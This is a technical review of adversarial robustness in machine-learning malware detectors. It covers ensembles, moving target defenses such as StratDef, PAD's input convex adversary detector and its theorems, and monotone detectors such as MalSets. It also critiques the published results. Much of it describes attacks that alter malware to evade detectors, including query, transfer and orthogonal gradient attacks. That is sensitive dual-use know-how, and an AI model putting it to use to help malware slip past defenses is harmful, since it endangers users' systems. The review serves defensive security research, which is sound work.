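Averaging a robust network with a fragile one made evasion much easier, while combining them in a cascade generally preserved or improved robustness. The rules for combining them would lead us to expect this. The simplified cascade flags an app exactly when either network gives it a score of at least 0.5, so it produces the same labels as veto voting. The fragile network can therefore only add detections, whereas averaging lets it cancel them.

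However, the results for the two cascades in the table don't fit this rule. The network trained with 75 changes wrongly flagged 53 benign apps and the undefended network flagged 19, so their cascade could have flagged at most 72, but its reported rate corresponds to 83. The other cascade should have flagged at least as many benign apps as its more robust member, which flagged 78, but its reported rate corresponds to 60. Exchanging the two rows would resolve both problems, so they are probably swapped in the published table.

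If so, the most different pair did not have the highest detection rate at 25 or 100 changes, contrary to what Pulido-Cortázar and colleagues conclude. At 25 changes, the cascade still improved that pair's detection rate by about six points over the robust network alone, compared with a little over two for the other pair. At 100 changes, both gains were under one point. The experiment therefore gives some support to using dissimilar networks, but only against attackers who can make few changes. Some of the gain may come from flagging more apps, both malicious and benign, since these tests did not hold the false positive rate fixed.

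### Switching between models

A moving target defense is meant to deny attackers a fixed model to work on. *StratDef* (Rashid and Such, 2022) starts with a pool of decision trees, random forests, support vector machines and neural networks, some of them adversarially trained. It scores each model by adding its accuracy, F1 and AUC (a measure of how well it ranks malware above benign programs) and subtracting its false positive and false negative rates. It then selects either the highest-scoring models or the best model from each family.

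For each query, StratDef picks one selected model at random. One way to set the probabilities is by rank:

pᵢ = rᵢ / Σ rⱼ,

where the best model has the highest rank number r. With four models, the probabilities are 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%. Another way treats the problem as a game in which the defender commits to a set of probabilities and the attacker responds. Because only one model runs per query, StratDef is about as fast as a single detector, while voting has to wait for every member.

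Choosing a model at random can help when no altered version fools every model. Suppose there are two models and each altered version fools only one of them. An attacker who knows which model is in use can always succeed, but if the defender picks either model with equal probability for each submission, each attempt succeeds only half the time. The protection weakens if the attacker can resubmit. If the defender picks one model 40% of the time, a version that fools only that model has a 78% chance of getting through at least once in three tries.

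Switching between members can't beat the best member on average against malware that the attacker has prepared in advance. If StratDef picks member i with probability pᵢ, and that member catches a share dᵢ of the malware, StratDef's expected share is Σ pᵢdᵢ, which can't exceed the largest dᵢ. Any advantage has to come from making it harder for the attacker to find malware that evades detection.

Rashid and Such tested StratDef on Drebin and on Windows programs with the same 22,761 features that Al-Dujaili and colleagues used. The attacker had the training data but not the models, so it attacked substitute models. When every query was altered malware from the strongest attacker, the best versions of StratDef caught 52.6% on Drebin and 100% on Windows. An undefended neural network caught 7% on Drebin and majority voting caught at most 30%. Single models with heavy adversarial training also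 caught more than 50% on Drebin and 90% on Windows, so most of the robustness was available without switching between models.

The defender had also used the attackers' datasets to choose the models and their probabilities. A separate test used an attack the defender had not prepared for, in which the attacker trained a substitute model on StratDef's outputs. This attack evaded StratDef at most 19% of the time on Drebin and less than 1% of the time on Windows.

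### Attacks designed for changing models

Those figures did not hold up against stronger attacks. *Effectiveness of Moving Target Defenses for Adversarial Attacks in ML-based Malware Detection* (Rashid and Such, 2023) tested StratDef and three other moving target defenses. The other three were DeepMTD, which generates new models while the system is idle, Morphence, which replaces its models after a set number of queries, and MTDeep, which uses game theory to choose which model classifies each input.

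They used two kinds of attack. The *transfer* attack trains several different types of substitute model and submits only altered malware that evades most of them. Earlier transfer attacks used one neural network, or several, without this extra check. The *query* attack starts from the malware itself and gradually introduces features of benign programs, using the detector's labels to see when it has succeeded. The table gives evasion rates, in percent, for attackers without access to the training data:

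| Dataset | Transfer: average | Transfer: highest | Query: average | Query: highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drebin | 56 | 96.3 | 72 | 99 |
| Androzoo | 50.3 | 96.1 | 90.3 | 100 |
| Windows | 12.9 | 42.3 | 69 | 91 |

The transfer averages include the older strategies. Rashid and Such give the increase over earlier strategies as more than 50% in their abstract but "up to 50%" in their list of contributions. The transfer rates count only malware that has already evaded the substitutes, so a stricter check that discards weak attempts can raise the rate without getting any more malware past the detector. The query attack does not use substitutes, and its high rates are the more worrying result.

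The transfer attack was weaker on Windows because the attacker could only add features there. On Androzoo, the transfer attack evaded StratDef less than 1% of the time, but the query attack succeeded more often. StratDef resisted the query attack better on Drebin, where about 20% of attempts evaded it. Veto voting resisted the query attack equally well there but raised many more false alarms. In the earlier *StratDef* experiments, veto voting's false positive rate had reached 25% on Drebin.

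Most of the moving target defenses were no harder to evade than a single adversarially trained network. One reason is that their behavior hardly changed. MTDeep's game always settled on one model, DeepMTD seldom produced models that behaved differently, and Morphence stayed fixed until it reached its query limit. When Rashid and Such took malware that had already evaded these three defenses and submitted it 100 times, it evaded them every time. StratDef did vary its answers, but resubmitted malware from the transfer attack still evaded it 95% of the time on Drebin, 65% on Androzoo and 53% on Windows. StratDef's models evidently shared many weaknesses on Drebin, so picking a different one seldom changed the result.

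Unexpectedly, substitutes trained on the defense's original training data sometimes worked worse than substitutes trained on its answers to queries. On Windows, the transfer attack never evaded StratDef when the attacker had the training data, but it had some success when the attacker had learned from StratDef's answers. Rashid and Such suggest that the answers reflect how the whole defense behaves, including how it combines its models, which the training data alone can't reveal.

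### Adapting the mixture on both sides

An attacker can also adapt the choice of methods. Zhang and colleagues tested 12 detectors on five security datasets, using 15 attacks and eight defenses. Their adaptive attacker combines the changes from several attacks and adjusts the weight of each to suit the detector. It searches for good weights with Bayesian optimization, which fits a statistical model to the results so far to decide what to try next. On a network-intrusion dataset, the attacker found its best mixture on the 19th attempt, and that mixture succeeded 99.5% of the time.

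Their defense, *robust ensemble adversarial training*, applies the same kind of search to training against several attacks. For a given set of weights wᵢ, the defender trains a detector to minimize

Σ wᵢ L(Aᵢ(x), y),

where Aᵢ(x) is the version of x that attack i produces. The defender then measures the share of samples on which *every* attack fails, and searches for the weights that make this share as large as possible. This share is 100% minus Tramèr and Boneh's max error. The max strategy never checks whether the finished detector resists every attack. The extra check is expensive, because each new set of weights requires another round of training.

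The malware results come from Bodmas, a collection of 57,293 malicious and 77,142 benign Windows programs, each described by 100 features. The table gives the share of altered samples that each defense classified correctly, in percent:

| Attack | Average of attacks | Max | Robust weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 14.71 | 88.59 | 90.99 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 40.24 | 98.20 | 94.89 |
| JSMA | 32.13 | 27.03 | 99.10 |
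| ZOSGD (estimates gradients from queries) | 97.30 | 97.30 | 99.10 |
| Boundary attack | 98.20 | 0.60 | 98.20 |
| HopSkipJump | 100 | 74.77 | 100 |
| Adaptive mixture | 14.71 | 0.60 | 90.99 |

The max strategy's score of 0.6% suggests that relying on the highest loss is risky. The boundary attack looks for altered samples that only just cross the line between "malicious" and "benign". Their loss is fairly low, so max may have discarded most of them during training. This could also explain max's low score against JSMA, which makes few changes, but not its high score against Carlini-Wagner, which also tries to keep changes small. Zhang and colleagues did not report which attacks max selected, so this explanation is a conjecture.

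The robust weights did far better, but the adaptive attack is a weaker test than it sounds. Every defense in the table scored the same against it as against the most effective single attack on that defense, so mixing methods gained nothing. An attacker who could choose a different method for each program might do better. If all six attacks were tested on the same samples, their failure rates imply that the robustly weighted detector would withstand all of them on 82% to 91% of samples.

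The detector appears to have been trained on the same six attacks used to test it, so the comparison doesn't show how it would handle an unfamiliar one. The comparison also omits false positive rates. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their method has no theoretical guarantee, and that their limits on the size of a change don't account for how much harder some features are to alter than others.

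## Adding a detector of tampered inputs: how PAD works

When the inner search stops on a low peak of the loss, the network trains on an example that is too easy. Mixtures and repeated rounds make the search more thorough but don't simplify the loss surface. With Principled Adversarial Malware Detection (PAD), Li and colleagues tried to simplify it by adding a second network, the *adversary detector*, which flags inputs that look tampered with. An attacker has to get past both networks, and they designed the second one so that the search for the worst altered malware would have only one peak.

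They call the result a provable defense. The second network simplifies the search somewhat, but the theorems guarantee almost nothing at the scale of their experiments, and the trained networks don't meet the theorems' conditions.

### Three possible answers

PAD's malware detector is an ordinary neural network with two hidden layers of 200 units. The adversary detector reads the same feature vector x and gives it a score, ψ(x), which should be higher when x looks less like the vector of a real program. PAD compares this score with a threshold τ and combines the two results as follows:

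| Malware detector's label | ψ(x) at or below τ | ψ(x) above τ |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious | Malicious | Malicious |
| Benign | Benign | Not sure |

"Not sure" means that PAD does not label the app, which needs further analysis. An attack succeeds only if the malware detector labels the altered malware benign and ψ is at or below τ.

The adversary detector works like an ensemble member that can veto a "harmless" label, except that PAD sends the vetoed app for analysis instead of labeling it malicious. The adversary detector can't clear a harmless app that the malware detector has flagged, so it doesn't reduce false alarms. It also causes PAD to withhold labels from some harmless apps because they look unusual. In most of their tests, Li and colleagues set the threshold τ so that 5% of the apps in a validation set scored above it. If harmless apps scored above it at the same rate, PAD would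 withhold a label from up to 50 of every 1,000.

### One objective for two networks

The two networks train together. Let φ be the adversary detector's parameters and G its loss, and keep θ and L for the malware detector. The objective is then

min over θ and φ of E[ L(θ, x, y) + G(φ, x) + β₁ · L(θ, x′, 1) + β₂ · G(φ, x′) ],

where x′ is the altered malware that solves

max L(θ, x′, 1) − λψ(x′), with u ≤ x′ ≤ v.

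The first two terms train the networks on unaltered programs and the last two on altered malware. The inner search now looks for a version that fools the malware detector without looking too suspicious to the adversary detector, and λ sets how much suspicion counts. Suppose that τ is 1 and the search is choosing between two versions of the same malware:

| Version | L | ψ | L − 0.1ψ | L − ψ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
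| A | 2.5 | 3.0 | 2.2 | −0.5 |
| B | 1.2 | 0.4 | 1.16 | 0.8 |

The malware detector gives A an 8% probability of being malicious and B 30%, so it misses both. With λ = 0.1, the search picks A, which the adversary detector would flag. With λ = 1, it picks B, which is the more useful training example because it gets past both networks.

Li and colleagues tried powers of ten from 0.001 to 1,000 for λ and chose 1. They set β₂, the weight of altered malware in training the adversary detector, to 1. They set β₁, its weight in training the malware detector, to 0.1 on Drebin and 0.01 on Malscan. A large β₁ would cause more false alarms.

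### A network that is convex in its input

A function is *convex* if a straight line between any two points on its graph never passes below the graph. A bowl is convex, and a dome is *concave*. PAD's adversary detector is an input convex neural network, a design that *Input Convex Neural Networks* (2016) introduced. Each layer computes

zᵢ₊₁ = σ(Wᵢzᵢ + Sᵢx + bᵢ),

where zᵢ is the previous layer's output, x is the original input, bᵢ is a constant and σ is the activation function. The first layer has only the Sᵢx term.

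The output is convex in x if the weights Wᵢ are non-negative and σ is convex and never decreases. The first layer applies σ to a linear function of x, which gives a convex function. The next layer adds up these convex functions with non-negative weights, then adds the linear term Sᵢx, so the sum is also convex. Applying σ to the sum preserves convexity. The same argument applies to each later layer, up to the output.

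The signs of the weights affect whether the output is convex. The common activation ReLU returns its input if that is positive and 0 otherwise. Adding ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x) with weights of 1 gives |x|, which is V-shaped and convex. If both weights are −1, the result is −|x|, an upside-down V that peaks at 0 and is not convex.

The weights Sᵢ can have either sign, since they only multiply the input. These direct connections partly compensate for the non-negative weights elsewhere in the network, because later layers receive the input itself as well as the outputs of earlier units. Training can still push a Wᵢ below zero. *Learning Regularization Functionals for Inverse Problems* (2025) describes two ways to keep these weights non-negative. The original method sets negative weights to zero after every update, and the alternative writes each weight as a square or an exponential so that it can't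 become negative.

PAD's version has two hidden layers of 200 units. For σ, Li and colleagues suggest a smooth function, "e.g., ELU or Sigmoid," but only ELU keeps the network convex. The exponential linear unit (ELU) equals x for positive x and, in its standard form, eˣ − 1 for negative x. Its slope rises from 0 to 1 and stays there, so it meets both conditions. The sigmoid's slope rises until x = 0 and then falls, so the function is convex for negative x and concave for positive x. A network with sigmoid units can have the extra peaks this design was meant to rule out.

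The adversary detector's loss raises a related problem. Li and colleagues define it as

G = t · log ψ(x) + (1 − t) · log(1 − ψ(x)),

where t is 1 for a tampered vector and 0 for an original. (Since training minimizes G, the formula needs a minus sign in front.) The logarithms require ψ to lie between 0 and 1, but nothing in a convex network keeps it there. The usual way to force a score into that range is to apply a sigmoid at the end, which can destroy convexity. A simple repair is to apply the sigmoid only inside G and use the score before the sigmoid as ψ everywhere else. The published formulas don't include this step.

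Convexity also means that the adversary detector can't, in general, single out fractional vectors. Li and colleagues hope it will treat them as anomalies, which would reduce the need to search over exact 0/1 vectors. But if ψ is at or below τ for two real apps, it is also at or below τ for every blend of them, including the vector with 0.5 wherever the two apps differ. A convex function on a box also reaches its highest value at a corner, and the corners here are the 0/1 vectors.

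### Random noise and the training loop

The adversary detector can start learning without any adversarial examples. Li and colleagues make a noisy copy of each training vector by setting at least half of its features, chosen at random, to their maximum values. The adversary detector learns to give these copies high scores and the originals low ones.

Such copies look nothing like malware with three or four added features. A detector trained only on noise can learn to recognize huge changes and still overlook small ones. PAD therefore also trains the adversary detector on the results of the inner search. For each batch of 128 apps, the procedure is as follows:

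1. Make a noisy copy of every app in the batch.
2. Alter each malicious app for 50 steps with the stepwise mixture, which picks the best of three gradient directions at every step, using L − λψ instead of L alone.
3. Compute the combined loss on the original apps, the noisy copies and the altered malware.
4. Update the parameters of both networks.

Li and colleagues trained for 50 passes through the Drebin data and 80 through Malscan. They gave the adversary detector fractional versions of the altered malware, without the final rounding to 0s and 1s.

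As the malware detector improves, the search has to find other versions, and as the adversary detector improves, those versions have to look more ordinary. But the search alters only malware, so the adversary detector is also trained to distinguish malicious apps from benign ones. Li and colleagues found signs that it scores even unaltered malware as more suspicious than benign apps, so its score does not measure tampering alone.

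On one processor core, checking an app took an average of 1.72 seconds for Drebin and 8.91 seconds for Malscan. Most of that time went to extracting features, and little to running the networks.

### How the penalty removes extra peaks

A one-dimensional example shows how subtracting a convex function can help the search. Suppose the input is a single number x between −2 and 2, the unaltered malware is at 0, and the malware detector's loss is L(x) = sin²x. The loss is 0 there and rises to a peak of 1 at x = ±1.57. Its *curvature*, the rate at which its slope changes, is at most 2. Suppose also that the adversary detector computes ψ(x) = x², which has a curvature of 2 everywhere. The curvature of L − λψ is then at most 2 − 2λ, which is negative once λ exceeds 1.

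| λ | Highest curvature of L − λψ | Best x for the search | L at that point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | −1.57 or 1.57 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 1 | −0.95 or 0.95 | 0.66 |
| 1.5 | −1 | 0 | 0.00 |

With λ = 1.5, the objective is concave and its single peak is the unaltered malware. A gradient search with suitable steps will reach that peak from any starting point. The penalty that makes the search easy also makes every change to the malware lower the objective, so the network would learn nothing from the result.

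This trade-off comes from *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training* (2017), whose argument Li and colleagues adapted for PAD. That paper penalizes an altered input by its distance from the original. If the loss is smooth, a large enough penalty makes the inner problem concave, but a larger penalty also trains the model for less robustness.

The loss has to be *smooth*, which here means that its slope changes at a limited rate. A ReLU network's loss has kinks where the slope jumps, and no multiple of x² can cancel an upward jump. Li and colleagues therefore replaced ReLU with ELU in the malware detector as well, which slightly lowered accuracy in their early experiments.

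PAD's different functions have different shapes, so the word "convex" applies to only part of the system:

| Function | What varies | Shape |
|---|---|---|
| Adversary detector's score, ψ | The input | Convex, with a suitable activation |
| Malware detector's loss, L | The input | Generally neither convex nor concave |
| Inner objective, L − λψ | The input | Concave if λψ outweighs the upward curvature of L in every direction |
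| Training objective | The two networks' parameters | Not convex |

### What the theorems state

Li and colleagues support this design with a proposition about the shape of the inner objective and two theorems about how training converges. These use three constants:

- a is an upper limit on how fast the gradient of L changes. If the input moves by a distance r, the gradient changes by at most a · r.
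- M is the same kind of upper limit for ψ.
- m is a lower limit for ψ, so its gradient changes by at least m · r. A convex function with m above zero is *strongly convex*, which means that it curves upward by at least some fixed amount in every direction.

Let J = L − λψ be the inner objective. Proposition 2 states that if λm > a, then for any change δ within the box,

(λm − a)/2 · ‖δ‖² ≤ J(x) + ⟨∇J(x), δ⟩ − J(x + δ) ≤ (λM + a)/2 · ‖δ‖².

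The middle expression is how far J falls below the straight-line prediction from its gradient at x. The left side guarantees that J bends downward in every direction, and the right side limits how sharply. In the one-dimensional example, a, m and M are all 2, so with λ = 1.5 the two constants are λm − a = 1 and λM + a = 5.

Theorem 1 concerns the inner search. Let x* be the best vector in the box, x_T the vector after T steps, and d the number of features. Under the same condition,

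[J(x*) − J(x_T)] / [J(x*) − J(x)] ≤ exp( −(T/d) · (λm − a)/(λM + a) ).

The left side is the share of the possible improvement that the search has not yet achieved. It starts at 1 and, by the theorem, shrinks by at least a fixed proportion with each step.

Theorem 2 concerns the outer minimization. Let H(θ) be the average loss on the best possible altered examples. The theorem also requires that the gradients change at a limited rate as the parameters change, and that the variance of the gradients from random batches is at most ζ². After N updates with a prescribed learning rate,

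(average of E‖∇H‖² over the updates) ≤ ζ · √(8ΔK/N) + 2c.

Δ is the difference between the initial value of H and its minimum, and K limits how fast the gradient of H changes. The term c comes from the inner search's remaining error. (The published statement omits the square on the left, but the proof derives the bound for the squared length.)

As N grows, the first term on the right shrinks and the second stays, so the gradient shrinks on average to a level that depends on how well the inner search works. Training therefore approaches a *stationary point*, where small changes to the parameters barely affect the loss. Because the outer problem isn't convex, that point could be a poor local minimum or a saddle, and the loss on altered malware could still be high. The theorem doesn't establish how many altered apps the finished detector will catch.

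### Fifty steps and 10,000 features

Theorem 1 gives a very weak guarantee because there are so many features. Since m can't exceed M, the fraction (λm − a)/(λM + a) can't exceed 1. With 50 steps and 10,000 features, the bound on the remaining gap is therefore at best exp(−0.005), or 99.5%, so the theorem guarantees at most half a percent of the possible improvement. To guarantee halving the gap would take at least 10,000 × ln 2 steps, or about 6,900. If the fraction were 1/5, as in the one-dimensional example with λ = 1.5, it would take about 34,700.

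This bound is the worst case, and the actual search may do far better. The bound is divided by d because the l1 direction changes one feature at a time and may capture only a small part of the gradient. If every step followed the l2 direction with the ideal step size, the same argument would give a bound without d, and with a fraction of 1/5, 50 steps would close almost the entire gap. This stronger result doesn't apply to PAD, because its search chooses among all three directions and compares them only after rounding.

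Theorem 2 has the same weakness, because c contains the same exponential factor. Fifty search steps reduce c by at most half a percent compared with no search, and further training does not remove the rest. The theorem also covers only plain gradient descent on the malware detector's loss, whereas Li and colleagues trained both networks at once with the Adam algorithm.

The proof of Theorem 1 also assumes a search that differs from PAD's in several ways. The assumed search sets each step size by dividing a measure of the gradient's length by λM + a, so its steps shrink as it nears the peak, whereas PAD uses fixed step sizes. Li and colleagues acknowledge in their appendix that the assumed step size is "not always held."

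A search with a fixed step size can fail to converge even when the objective is concave. For example, if the search maximizes J(x) = −(x − 0.3)² on the interval from 0 to 1, starting from 0, the proof's formula gives a first step of 0.3, which reaches the maximum. With a fixed step of 1, the search moves to 1, then back to 0, and repeats this forever.

The proof also assumes that every direction has length 1. The l1 and l2 directions do, but the l-infinity direction changes all 10,000 features at once and has length 100. Using a smaller step fixes this part of the proof without changing the final bound.

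The limits of the box cause a more serious problem. Suppose the gradient is (3, 1) but the first feature can't change. The l1 direction changes only the first feature, so moving the result back into the box cancels the step. This step counts as progress in the proof, although the search hasn't moved. The other two directions would still change the second feature, but the proof doesn't show that the search would choose one of them.

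### Whether the adversary detector is strongly convex

The theorems depend on the condition λm > a. In *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, a large enough penalty always meets this condition, because the penalty is a distance that the defender chooses to be strongly convex. For example, half the squared distance from the original input has a curvature of 1 in every direction. Li and colleagues replaced this distance with a learned one because malware can change a great deal and still work. But a learned network only has to be convex, not strongly convex, so it can have flat regions.

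The activation is one source of flatness. *Learning Invariances with Generalised Input-Convex Neural Networks* (2022) proves that an input convex network is *strictly* convex, meaning that its graph contains no straight segments. The proof requires a strictly convex, increasing activation. ELU isn't strictly convex, because it is a straight line for positive inputs.

The network's size is a bigger obstacle. Each unit in the first hidden layer receives the 10,000 features only through one weighted sum, and so does each direct connection from the input to a second-layer unit or to the output. With two layers of 200 units, ψ depends on at most 401 weighted sums. The input can therefore move in at least 9,599 independent directions without changing any of these sums, and ψ is constant along all of them. This makes m zero whatever the activation, so no value of λ satisfies λm > a.

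The malware detector's loss can change in directions where ψ is flat, because the loss depends on another 200 weighted sums and nothing in PAD's design ties them to the adversary detector's sums. These directions would be harmless if the loss were flat in them too, but where it curves upward, raising λ has no effect.

Li and colleagues checked the shape of the inner objective by computing the eigenvalues of its Hessian matrix, which give the curvature in each of 10,000 perpendicular directions. A concave function has no positive eigenvalues, and a strongly concave one has eigenvalues that are all below some fixed negative number. With λ = 1, they computed the eigenvalues at 100 test apps from each dataset, then sorted and averaged them.

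Most of the average eigenvalues were close to zero, which fits the network's size, since at most 601 of the 10,000 can differ from zero. PAD also had some large negative eigenvalues, while an ordinary network had small positive ones, so the adversary detector made the objective curve downward in some directions. But positive eigenvalues remained on Malscan. Li and colleagues acknowledge this and note that PAD was robust there anyway, which suggests that its robustness doesn't depend on meeting the theorems' conditions.

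Even the Drebin result is weaker evidence than it looks. The average eigenvalue can be negative when some apps have a positive one. The measurements also describe the objective only at the test apps, whereas the theorems require it to be concave throughout the box that the search can explore.

### Concave objectives and 0/1 vectors

If PAD met every condition, the theorems would still describe a search over fractional vectors, and rounding could still undo its progress. Consider two features and the objective

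J(p, q) = −10(p + q − 1.2)² − 0.1(p − q)².

J is strongly concave and peaks at (0.6, 0.6), where J = 0. Rounding that point gives (1, 1), where J = −6.4. The best 0/1 vectors are (1, 0) and (0, 1), where J = −0.5, so a search that finds the exact peak and then rounds it misses both.

Concavity alone doesn't make the best 0/1 vector easier to find. Every 0 or 1 equals its own square, so a defender can subtract any multiple of Σ(xᵢ² − xᵢ) from a smooth loss without changing its value at any 0/1 vector. A large enough multiple makes the resulting function strongly concave without a second network, but finding the best 0/1 vector is exactly as hard as before.

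### The attacker's own problem

The inner objective also differs from what an attacker wants, because an attacker only has to keep ψ at or below τ, not minimize it. If τ is 3 in the one-dimensional example, the adversary detector accepts every x between −1.73 and 1.73, including both peaks of the loss at ±1.57. A search with λ = 1.5 misses these peaks and returns the unaltered malware, but an attacker who uses a smaller λ, or who treats τ as a strict limit, can find them.

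Li and colleagues try to connect the two problems through their Proposition 1. They measure how far an input lies outside the normal range by

C(x′) = max{0, ψ(x′) − τ},

and ask for the highest loss over all distributions of altered malware for which this distance is zero on average. The proposition turns that limit into a penalty on C. But C is zero for every input that the adversary detector accepts, so subtracting a multiple of it adds no curvature there. In the example, both peaks remain however large λ is. The version that can be concave penalizes ψ itself, including among accepted inputs, and so answers a different question.

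The theorems therefore don't guarantee that PAD resists altered versions of any particular app, or every attack weaker than the one used in training. In the version accepted by the journal, Li and colleagues describe PAD more cautiously, saying that it "encourages convergence guarantees" and that training proceeds "heuristically with theoretical treatments." Repeating the max mixture for five rounds lowered PAD-SMA's accuracy by less than two points. This fits the idea of a simpler landscape with few peaks, but it could also happen if gradient searches make little progress on the objective.

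### A guarantee that doesn't depend on the search

Some detectors offer a narrower guarantee that follows from their design. A detector is *monotone* if adding a feature to an app never lowers the app's malware score. An attacker who can only add features can't get a detected malicious app past a monotone detector, however long they search or however much they know. The unaltered app already has the lowest score of any version the attacker could make, so the defender doesn't have to search for the worst case.

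A neural network is monotone if all its weights are non-negative and its activation functions never decrease. In an input convex network, only the weights on connections from the input can be negative, so adding a feature can still lower the score.

Monotonicity usually lowers accuracy, because no feature can count as evidence that an app is harmless. *More Is Never Less* (Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro, 2026) reduced this loss with an Android detector called MalSets, which treats an app as a set of features. A general text encoder turns each feature's name into a list of numbers, and a small network converts that list into 200 scores. For each of the 200 scores, MalSets keeps only the highest value among the app's features. A final layer adds up these maxima using non-negative weights.

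If an attacker adds a set of features o to an app S, the new maxima are

r(S ∪ o) = max(r(S), r(o)) ≥ r(S),

where the comparison applies to each position separately. None of the maxima can fall, and the final layer can't turn a rise into a lower score. Only that layer has to be monotone, so the text encoder and the small network remain free to learn any pattern. The encoder can also process feature names that did not appear in the training data.

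Herzog and colleagues tested this on apps from Google Play over 30 months, retraining each detector every month. Their white-box attack inserted up to 100 pieces of code from benign apps, each time choosing the piece that lowered the score most. The table gives F1 without an attack and the average evasion rate under this one, in percent:

| Detector | Non-negative weights | F1 | Evasion rate |
|---|---|---|---|
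| Ordinary network | None | 37.5 | 100.0 |
| Ordinary network | Output layer | 17.5 | 100.0 |
| Ordinary network | Every layer | 13.1 | 0.0 |
| MalSets without its monotone layer | None | 48.1 | 96.5 |
| MalSets | Final layer | 38.4 | 0.0 |

MalSets also had an evasion rate of zero under the other four attacks, as its design guarantees. Monotonicity lowered its F1 score by almost ten points, but MalSets did slightly better than the ordinary network. The F1 scores are much lower than those in the PAD experiments, partly because the test apps appeared after the initial training period. Herzog and colleagues did not test PAD, so their results don't show which defense would do better on the same apps.

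The guarantee covers only attacks that add features. Herzog and colleagues exclude attacks that remove or hide them, whereas PAD's box allows both. In the earlier five-feature example, a monotone detector could give the camera and the network-status check zero weight. Adding them would then leave the malware's score at 2.5, but hiding the text-sending call through reflection would still lower it to 0.5.

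A defender may be able to extend the guarantee by changing the features. *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (2025) proves that, for a stated set of attacks, every robust detector is equivalent to a monotone one on suitably transformed features, and proposes learning the transformation and the classifier together. In the five-feature example, the defender could merge the direct text-sending call and the use of reflection into one feature that is 1 if either is present. Hiding the call through reflection would then leave that feature at 1, so the score wouldn't fall. But the feature would also be 1 for every harmless app that uses reflection, so the detector could no longer tell such an app apart from one that calls the text-sending function directly.

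## Testing PAD against attackers who know about it

PAD lacks the kind of guarantee that a monotone detector has, so the evidence for it is experimental. Li and colleagues tested PAD-SMA and seven other defenses, first against attackers who ignore the adversary detector and then against attackers who try to evade it too. PAD-SMA caught far more malware than AT-MaxMA under the iterated max mixture, but only slightly more under mimicry. In later tests with longer searches, attackers evaded both defenses most of the time.

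### Eight defenses on two datasets

The Drebin data contain 5,560 malicious and 42,333 benign apps, and Malscan contains 11,583 malicious and 11,613 benign apps from 2011 to 2018. Li and colleagues left out features that an attacker can easily rename, such as the names of app components, and kept the 10,000 most frequent remaining features. Component names made up most of the features in Li and Li's 2020 experiments.

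All eight defenses use a malware detector with two hidden layers of 200 units:

| Defense | Malware detector | Adversary detector |
|---|---|---|
| DNN | Ordinary training | None |
| AT-rFGSM | Trained against l-infinity PGD with random rounding | None |
| AT-MaxMA | Trained against the max mixture of three PGD attacks | None |
| KDE | Ordinary training | Compares activity in the last hidden layer with activity on normal apps |
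| DLA | Ordinary training | Network that reads the activity of every layer, trained on adversarial examples |
| DNN+ | Has an extra class for adversarial examples | Built into the extra class |
| ICNN | Ordinary training | PAD's convex network, trained only on random noise |
| PAD-SMA | Trained against the stepwise mixture | PAD's convex network, trained on noise and the stepwise mixture |

Li and colleagues gave every adversary detector the same 5% threshold as PAD's.

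### Attacks that ignore the adversary detector

An *oblivious* attack targets only the malware detector, while an *adaptive* attack targets both models. The table gives the share of attacked Drebin malware that each defense caught, in percent:

| Defense | Max mixture, oblivious | Max mixture, adaptive | Stepwise mixture, oblivious | Stepwise mixture, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KDE | 96.46 | 0.18 | 32.09 | 16.36 |
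| DLA | 96.82 | 0.00 | 27.82 | 0.00 |
| DNN+ | 29.64 | 0.00 | 31.18 | 8.64 |
| ICNN | 96.64 | 0.09 | 32.36 | 0.00 |
| PAD-SMA | 97.64 | 89.09 | 94.27 | 94.46 |

Under the oblivious max mixture, ICNN looks almost as good as PAD-SMA. When the attacker takes the convex network into account, ICNN's accuracy drops from 96.64% to 0.09%, which is one correctly classified app out of 1,100. The convex design therefore gives little protection without adversarial training.

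The oblivious max mixture is easy to detect because it changes many features. The stepwise mixture stops as soon as the malware detector classifies the app as benign, so it often makes only a few changes. These get about two thirds of the malware past ICNN, even though the attacker knows nothing about the convex network. A tester who used only attacks with large changes would miss this weakness.

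The adaptive version of the stepwise mixture was slightly less effective against PAD-SMA than the oblivious version on both Drebin and Malscan. On Malscan, PAD-SMA caught 97.48% under the adaptive attack and 96.68% under the oblivious one. But an attacker who knows about the adversary detector can still run the oblivious attack, so extra knowledge can't make the attacker's best option worse. The adaptive search must have missed some evasive versions of the malware that the simpler search found.

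### Searching for a way past both networks

An adaptive attacker must also keep the suspicion score ψ at or below the threshold τ. PGD can't enforce this limit one feature at a time, as it does with the box constraint, because ψ depends on all the features together.

One solution is to maximize L − λψ, as PAD does in training. The best penalty weight λ can differ between apps, so Li and colleagues searched powers of ten from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁵ for each app. Testing with a single fixed weight could make the defense look stronger than it is.

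An *orthogonal* attack tries to avoid choosing a weight. Let g be the gradient of the malware detector's loss and h the gradient of ψ. The attacker removes the part of g that would change ψ:

d = g − (⟨g, h⟩ / ‖h‖²) · h.

A small step along d raises the loss while leaving ψ almost unchanged. The attacker can also lower ψ without much effect on the loss.

For example, if g = (3, 1) and h = (1, 1), then d = (1, −1), so the attacker raises the first feature and lowers the second by the same amount. But if the second feature is already 0, the box constraint reduces the step to (1, 0), which raises ψ. Rounding to 0s and 1s can disturb the balance in the same way.

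PAD-SMA caught 97.64% of the Drebin malware and 99.65% of the Malscan malware under each of the five orthogonal attacks, the same as without an attack. Li and colleagues attribute this to PAD's concave loss and to the rule they used to score each step. However, an ordinary adaptive l1 attack got 10.28% of the Drebin malware past PAD-SMA, compared with 2.36% without an attack, so evasive versions existed that the orthogonal attacks failed to find. The orthogonal attacks nearly always defeated ICNN when they took l1 steps or used a mixture, so they can work, but they were a poor test of PAD-SMA.

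### PAD-SMA and AT-MaxMA

The next table compares the three adversarially trained defenses under adaptive attacks. For AT-rFGSM and AT-MaxMA, which have no adversary detector, these are ordinary white-box attacks. The figures are accuracies under attack, in percent:

| Attack | Drebin: AT-rFGSM | Drebin: AT-MaxMA | Drebin: PAD-SMA | Malscan: AT-rFGSM | Malscan: AT-MaxMA | Malscan: PAD-SMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
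| PGD-l1 | 44.46 | 80.91 | 89.72 | 6.00 | 71.68 | 84.87 |
| PGD-l2 | 89.73 | 96.27 | 97.18 | 63.94 | 81.55 | 95.90 |
| PGD-l-infinity | 96.55 | 98.09 | 97.46 | 99.16 | 99.52 | 99.45 |
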